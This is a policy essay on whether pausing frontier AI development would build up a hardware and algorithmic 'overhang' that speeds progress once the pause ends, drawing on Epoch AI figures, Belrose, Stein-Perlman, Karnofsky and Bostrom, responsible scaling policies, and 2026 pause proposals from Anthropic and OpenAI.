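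How investors would respond to a pause is harder to predict. Epoch AI expects capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Some of that spending presumably anticipates better models than today's, and a long pause would make it less attractive. A six-month pause might hardly affect spending, since the largest data centers take about two years to build and companies would mostly finish the ones they had started.

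Weaker demand would probably cut the number of chips more than it would slow the improvement from one generation to the next. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip, which went on sale in 2025, gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016. That is an improvement of about 49% a year, and for most of those nine years AI companies were buying far fewer chips than they do now. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing much faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024, and that growth depends on ever larger orders.

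The timing of a pause also matters, because price-performance improves in spurts. It grew by only about 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A one-year pause could therefore create either almost no surplus from this source or a fairly large one.

### How quickly developers could use the surplus

In the comments on Belrose's essay, Stein-Perlman questioned whether chip prices were limiting the largest training runs. In 2023, nobody had spent a billion dollars training a language model, and developers had only recently passed ten million. He did not know why they had not spent more, but guessed that returns might diminish sharply if models grew more than a couple of orders of magnitude beyond familiar ones, or that engineers might struggle to make a very large cluster work on one model. If either guess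 is right, cheaper chips alone would not produce a jump.

As a thought experiment, he also asked how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if somebody had trained it with as much compute in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, capability depends almost entirely on compute, and a developer could jump several steps at once after a pause. If it would have been much weaker, developers also need the methods and experience they gain by building successive models, and a pause would prevent them from gaining some of these.

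The growth since then fits his view that budgets and engineering mattered more than chip prices. Training costs have risen by a factor of 3.5 a year, while price-performance has improved by a factor of 1.49 a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing accounts for only about a quarter of the growth in training compute.

Developers have much less unspent money available than they did in 2023. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. AI investment already takes up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. A determined developer might have found a hundred times its usual training budget in 2023, but that is no longer realistic.

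Developers could instead take chips from other work, but customers would be using many of those chips, so developers would have to give up revenue or outbid other users. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year through a three-year pause, it would be 27 times as large by the end. To train a model with 125 times as much compute as before, a developer would still have to use nearly five times as large a share of the world's chips, or train for longer. So even if a pause didn't affect demand for chips, a full return to trend would be difficult.

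Even without a pause, that trend would be hard to sustain. Epoch AI expects that within a few years, the top developers will no longer be able to increase their share of the world's compute. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as total production, unless AI itself greatly speeds up the economy. Anyone who assumes the 2020s trend would have continued will therefore overestimate how much AI would catch up after a pause.

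Developers could avoid some of the delay after a pause. Under a limit on the largest training runs, they could still test ideas on small models, prepare data and plan the next big run, which might then begin the day the limit ended. But they could not find out in advance what goes wrong at sizes between the limit and that run.

### Algorithms under a limit on training

Algorithmic progress is the largest factor in the table and the least certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites efficiency gains of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is about 6. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds 1.6 when data and model size stay fixed, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025)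 gives 16 to 60 for matching a level of capability that somebody has already reached. Over three years, a gain of 1.6 times a year compounds to about 4 times, and 60 times a year to more than 200,000 times. These estimates measure somewhat different things, but that explains only part of the disagreement.

The overhang argument depends partly on how much of this progress would continue if nobody could train a larger model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without various innovations of the past decade. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency at small scale, whereas an earlier study had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

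Much of the missing gain seems to come from improvements that are worth more at larger scales. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, so applying the result to today's models means extrapolating by several orders of magnitude.

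If the result holds at large scale, limiting the size of training runs also limits much of what researchers have been measuring as algorithmic progress. The commenter who multiplied a hardware factor by an algorithmic one would then have counted some of the growth twice, because part of the algorithmic gain appears only when compute grows. But during a pause, researchers might find a method whose advantage looks small on the models they can legally train, and discover its full value only when they first tried it at scale after the limit ended.

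Ho thinks that better data explains much of the progress too. Researchers could keep filtering and creating data during a pause. But distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, would help less if no stronger models appeared.

Existing AI could also do some of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modeled AI progress with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations. But the model leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would hold the research back, and a limit on training runs would create such a shortage. Stein-Perlman also comments that better AI speeds up AI research, so progress would tend to accelerate even without a pause, and a pause therefore makes a fast takeoff worse by less than one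 would naively think.

The size of the surplus therefore depends heavily on what a pause covers. One commenter on the 2024 essay thought that a pause on training only the largest models, which he considered the only realistic kind, would leave 90% of the overhang problem in place. That figure seems too high if much algorithmic progress depends on scale, but he was right that such a pause would let most other activity continue. After three years, developers would probably have many more chips, chips about three times as cost-effective, and some untested ideas. They could progress faster than usual for a while, but would be unlikely to make up all three years of lost progress within a few months.

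## Whether a later but faster advance would be worse, and how a pause could avoid it

Even partial catch-up after a pause would make some progress faster than normal. As a simple example with made-up numbers, suppose AI capability starts at level 0 and rises one level a year, and AI becomes dangerous at level 2. Suppose also that a three-year pause begins now, and that capability rises four levels a year once it ends.

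Level 2 arrives after 3.5 years instead of 2, so everyone has 18 more months to prepare. But the period between level 1 and level 2, when researchers have the models most like the dangerous ones, lasts three months instead of twelve. In the last row of the table, the same pause comes at level 1.

| | Level 2 arrives after | Time with AI below level 1 | Time with AI between levels 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
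| No pause | 2 years | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three-year pause at level 0 | 3.5 years | 39 months | 3 months |
| Three-year pause at level 1 | 4.25 years | 12 months | 39 months |

Let a month of safety work with the stronger models be worth *k* months with the weaker ones. Without a pause, the total is 12 + 12*k*. With the early pause, it is 39 + 3*k*, which is larger only if *k* is below 3. If growth after the pause is only twice as fast as normal, the break-even *k* rises to 5, and if growth doesn't speed up at all, the early pause always helps. The pause at level 1 gives a larger total than no pause for any *k*.

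The early pause does worse if the danger comes at a higher level. Progress after the pause runs at four times the normal speed, so AI is back on its old trend by the end of year four, at level 4. If the danger begins at level 4, the pause has not delayed it and has squeezed four years of progress into one.

### Total time or time with advanced models

Belrose's argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* implies a high value of *k*, since she thinks weak models give poor feedback about strong ones. Stein-Perlman's post for AI Impacts accepts part of this. He thinks time is more valuable near the end, when models are more powerful and people have a clearer idea of what dangerous ones look like. Smoother progress would also help governments, standard-setters and auditors prepare. Even so, he told Belrose that he would accept a small overhang in exchange for a moderate delay. He was more pessimistic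 than she was about alignment, but more hopeful that research on current models would apply to powerful ones.

Some preparations take a long time however good the models are. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that adequate information security could take years to build up, and that nobody could predict when the breakthroughs needed for alignment would come. He also thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023. Both points are reasons to value total time. But people have to use that time, and one commenter under Belrose's essay thought a pause would be useful only insofar as governments used it to set up rules that reduce the risk after it ends.

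The 2024 essay against the overhang argument questions the twelve-month figure in the table's first row. A pause reduces researchers' time with advanced models only if developers use up the surplus faster than a normal takeoff would have happened. People who think the last stretch matters most often expect it to be short even without a pause, perhaps a couple of years, so researchers would lose much time only if developers exhausted the surplus within months, or a year at most. In the model, if AI's own help with research would have cut the last step to four months without any pause, the early pause shortens that step by one month instead of nine.

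Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the last stretch would be gradual. If intelligence has thresholds, as they argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that stretch is short with or without a pause, and a pause adds time before it. They also doubt that a rapid series of ever smarter AIs would teach people to make safe ones, because developers grow AIs through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers intend.

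Their comparison with the rise of humans shows that change can be smooth on one timescale and sudden on another. It doesn't establish how long a sudden step in AI would take, and a step that took two years would still give researchers a good deal to study. But the argument does weaken the case for the pause at level 1, because if nobody knows where the threshold is, a developer who plans to stop just short of it may already have crossed it.

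### Bostrom's case for pausing late

In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today, leaving future generations out of account. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by curing aging. Launching immediately then gives a longer life expectancy than never launching if the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfies (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* below about 97%.

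Waiting allows safety work to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. If the initial risk is *p* and it declines at a continuous rate *r*, the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 is the rate after it. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months for an initial risk of 20%, and about nine years for a risk of 50%.

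In this calculation, waiting can only lower the risk, so the possibility of an overhang is left out. Bostrom later includes it in a list of fourteen ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. He argues much as Belrose does, and adds that people would miss the chance to get used to weaker AI. In an extreme version, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, when nobody can govern it. Bostrom calls the items on his list "many and quite plausible", but doesn't estimate how likely or how harmful an overhang would be.

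A more detailed version of his model favors a pause after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, since researchers can test the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months, still fast for about a year, and then slower. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and it is sometimes worth hurrying to AGI to leave room for it.

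This resembles the table's last row because, in both cases, time with the strongest models counts for more. But Bostrom assumes the windfall in his model, so the result is not evidence that the windfall is real. His preference for short delays also depends on whose interests count. He notes that in his earlier work, which included future generations, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

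Bostrom listed overhang among the things that could go wrong with a pause. One reader replied that a pause which lets chips and algorithms improve has failed. In the reader's view, a successful pause would stop both until there was agreement that continuing was safe, and people would keep learning from the AI they already had. This is a fair defense of the pause the reader wants, but Bostrom was considering pauses that governments might actually adopt, and some of those would not restrict chips.

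### How much surplus different pauses leave

A pause that only caps the largest training runs leaves the most overhang, because developers keep acquiring chips and improving algorithms, and can apply both once the cap ends. Karnofsky called this a "partial pause" and warned that ending it could bring "extraordinarily fast progress" and a more intense international race. The cap could end because governments repealed it, because developers found a way of scaling up that it didn't cover, or because governments accepted safeguards that looked good but were inadequate.

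Hardware would also be plentiful for running any dangerous model that somebody trained despite the cap. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train but only about eight to run, so the training cluster could run more than a thousand copies. He added that tripling a model's size multiplies the compute needed to train it by nine but the compute needed to run it by only three, so this gap widens as models grow.

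Karnofsky nevertheless thought that a cap of this kind would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support and it stayed in place until there was a convincing scientific way to bound the risks. He thought a cap by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to overturn it. He had little confidence in either judgment. Neither cap would restrict chips or algorithms, so both would build up about the same surplus each year, but he expected the law to last and to push other countries to act.

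**Limits on chips.** Karnofsky would have preferred a worldwide pause that also covered making chips for large training runs and any algorithmic advance that would significantly improve general AI. This would leave a much smaller surplus but be much harder to achieve. One commenter thought such a pause would effectively dismantle Nvidia and seriously damage TSMC if it lasted more than ten years. Another replied that chipmakers might keep their position by building monitoring technology into their products.

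Matthew Barnett, who wrote against a long pause in the 2023 debate, doubted that restrictions on chips would work for long. The price of computation has halved every two to three years, so even a ban that raised the cost of making chips by 1,000% would lose its effect within about a decade. He thought algorithmic progress would be even harder to stop, because much of it comes from small experiments and published ideas. Stopping it, he believed, would require monitoring people worldwide and suppressing what they ordinarily consider free speech.

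Restricting only some of the inputs to AI progress could make a later advance faster. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats unspent investment, better hardware and better software as separate overhangs, and concludes that reducing one means increasing the others. If AGI is close, pausing improvements in software efficiency could greatly raise the maximum speed of takeoff, partly because developers could run more AIs as researchers when takeoff began. This is a stronger argument against stopping software research while spending on chips continues than against stopping everything.

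If a regulator raises the cap slowly, developers can only use the surplus slowly. Stein-Perlman recommended planning for the end of a cap from the start, ideally by raising it in steps or replacing it with safety audits of training runs. Karnofsky imagined repeated small increases in scale, each followed by another pause, possibly for decades. Each increase would require evidence that it carried negligible risk of catastrophe. In the model, lifting the cap gradually means growing two times as fast after the pause instead of four times.

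As long as a cap stays in force and nobody can evade it, the hardware surplus behind it causes no jump in AI progress, however large it gets. A pause that lasts until safeguards exist therefore avoids the problem of a fixed expiry date. But the surplus is still there when the safeguards arrive, and Stein-Perlman lists a condition being met among the ways a cap could disappear suddenly. So the condition for ending the pause has to cover how fast AI would advance afterwards, as well as how safe it is when the pause ends.

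### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

A responsible scaling policy is a developer's published rule that ties further development to safeguards and requires a halt if they are missing. Karnofsky had been helping to get developers to adopt such policies, and he saw them as conditional pauses, which people who think the dangers are remote could accept even if they would never agree to stop now. He said the policies were not enough by themselves and regulation should probably be stricter. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, and one reader wondered how much that had influenced his preference for these policies over an immediate pause.

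Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic's policy was a conditional pause. One complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would stop, for how long, and what would allow it to resume. Another called this lazy and quoted the policy's commitment to pause if certain safeguards were not ready for models of a defined level of danger. A third thought only one of the quoted passages stated a clear and specific condition, and that the policy still didn't specify how long a pause would last or what would end it.

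Those missing terms matter a great deal for an overhang because they determine whether a developer resumes in steps or uses all its accumulated compute on one run. If only one company pauses, it loses its lead, but the surplus is smaller than if all of them paused, because its competitors keep using new chips and methods.

### Whether the fear of a jump could make a pause permanent

Barnett argued that the overhang could make a pause politically hard to lift. The longer a pause lasts, the larger the jump people will expect afterwards, and the more reluctant they will be to end it. Governments might extend the pause repeatedly or lift it very slowly. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. As a precedent, he cited Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which was meant to last three months but became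 part of the plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. He also gave counterexamples, such as the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which scientists soon lifted.

Barnett's worry conflicts with Belrose's premise that a pause will end quickly or haphazardly. If fear of a jump keeps the pause in place, the jump doesn't happen, and if governments lift the pause very slowly, the jump is small. Someone can reasonably fear both outcomes without knowing which is more likely, but can't count the full harm of both against the same pause. The harm in Barnett's outcome is mainly the loss of AI's benefits, with the added danger that enforcing a very long ban might require something like a world police state.

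### Stopping just before AI can automate AI research

A pause at this point gives researchers the strongest models to study, but may leave the smallest margin for error. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a developer could use its chips to run many copies of it and speed up progress without first training a larger model. A surplus of chips that would be harmless with a weak model is therefore much more dangerous with one this capable.

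A LessWrong discussion considered how such a pause might fail. One participant suggested that governments would act only after AI had put huge numbers of people out of work, when it was already close to automating its own development. If research on algorithms remained legal, even a small gain in efficiency might then break the pause. Another replied that this scenario needs four things to be true:

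- Mass unemployment is by far the likeliest cause of a pause.
- AI that can cause it is almost able to automate AI research.
- The pause lasts long enough for the stock of compute to grow.
- Better algorithms defeat the pause before safety researchers have achieved anything useful.

The replier thought the conditions were unlikely to all hold. The first participant still thought the first two likely but was much less sure of the others. The last condition is in tension with Bostrom's windfall, because he expects safety research to be most productive in these months.

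Stein-Perlman also pointed out that a cap slightly below the compute needed for AGI might never be lifted. Developers would reach AGI under the cap through better algorithms and by using more compute to run their models. There would then be no jump from lifting the cap, but it would only have delayed AGI, not prevented it.

### The arguments of 2026

Overhang has mostly been a side issue in the recent debate. Anton Leicht comes closest to the older argument in *Press Play To Continue*, written in March 2026, a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data center construction. He counts "little to no 'compute overhang'" among three fortunate features of AI development so far, along with competition between private companies and democratic control of most of the supply chain. He argues that developers have found each breakthrough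 about as soon as the hardware allowed, so hardware limits the speed of progress, and governments can keep track of the few organizations that have enough hardware.

Leicht's main objection to a pause, however, is political. He thinks the coalition now calling for one, whose members have different complaints about AI, will probably fail. If the coalition did get a pause passed, he expects it would be domestic and come before any international agreement, and that chips, money and researchers would then move abroad. A halt on data centers would restrict hardware directly, so it is a poor example of the pause Belrose had in mind.

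A critic on LessWrong answered that compute overhang doesn't matter much, because taking humans out of AI research will speed up progress far more. The critic also objected that Leicht treats a pause as a fresh draw from the ways AI could develop, when its purpose is to buy time. Leicht accepted that he had not developed this part well. He added that after a pause, motivated developers might look for ways to build advanced AI that depend less on a complex supply chain. That would undo the low overhang he values, but he was mostly concerned with who would be in control.

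Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, is a satirical dialogue about China. A supporter keeps proposing a pause that would bind both the United States and China, and an opponent keeps attacking a pause by the United States alone. Some of his readers did raise hardware. One argued that China might agree to a pause because it is behind in chips, and could then use the pause to catch up unless the agreement also covered chip factories and research. This concern is about which country has the hardware surplus, and it would remain even if AI resumed at its normal speed.

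Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The organizers of a Center for AI Safety statement cited that decision in November when they called Anthropic unsafe, according to The Next Web, and the statement accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. That accusation concerns competition rather than overhang. Anthropic has also called for a worldwide pause in frontier development, which Hahn describes in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*. Hahn gives recursive self-improvement as the reason for the appeal, so it is closest to a pause before AI can automate AI research.

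OpenAI's latest proposal differs greatly from its 2023 statement. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Their reason was that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This argument doesn't depend on an overhang. Altman and Brockman also disclosed that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, which they said put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

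OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants to define the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. Developers would not cross the first limit until their monitoring of AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) also reports a warning from Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan that if a limit covers only pretraining, developers will do more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, and that this may be more dangerous. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining score, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore let AI keep improving through reinforcement learning. Only because it held back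 less progress might such a limit leave less to be released suddenly later.
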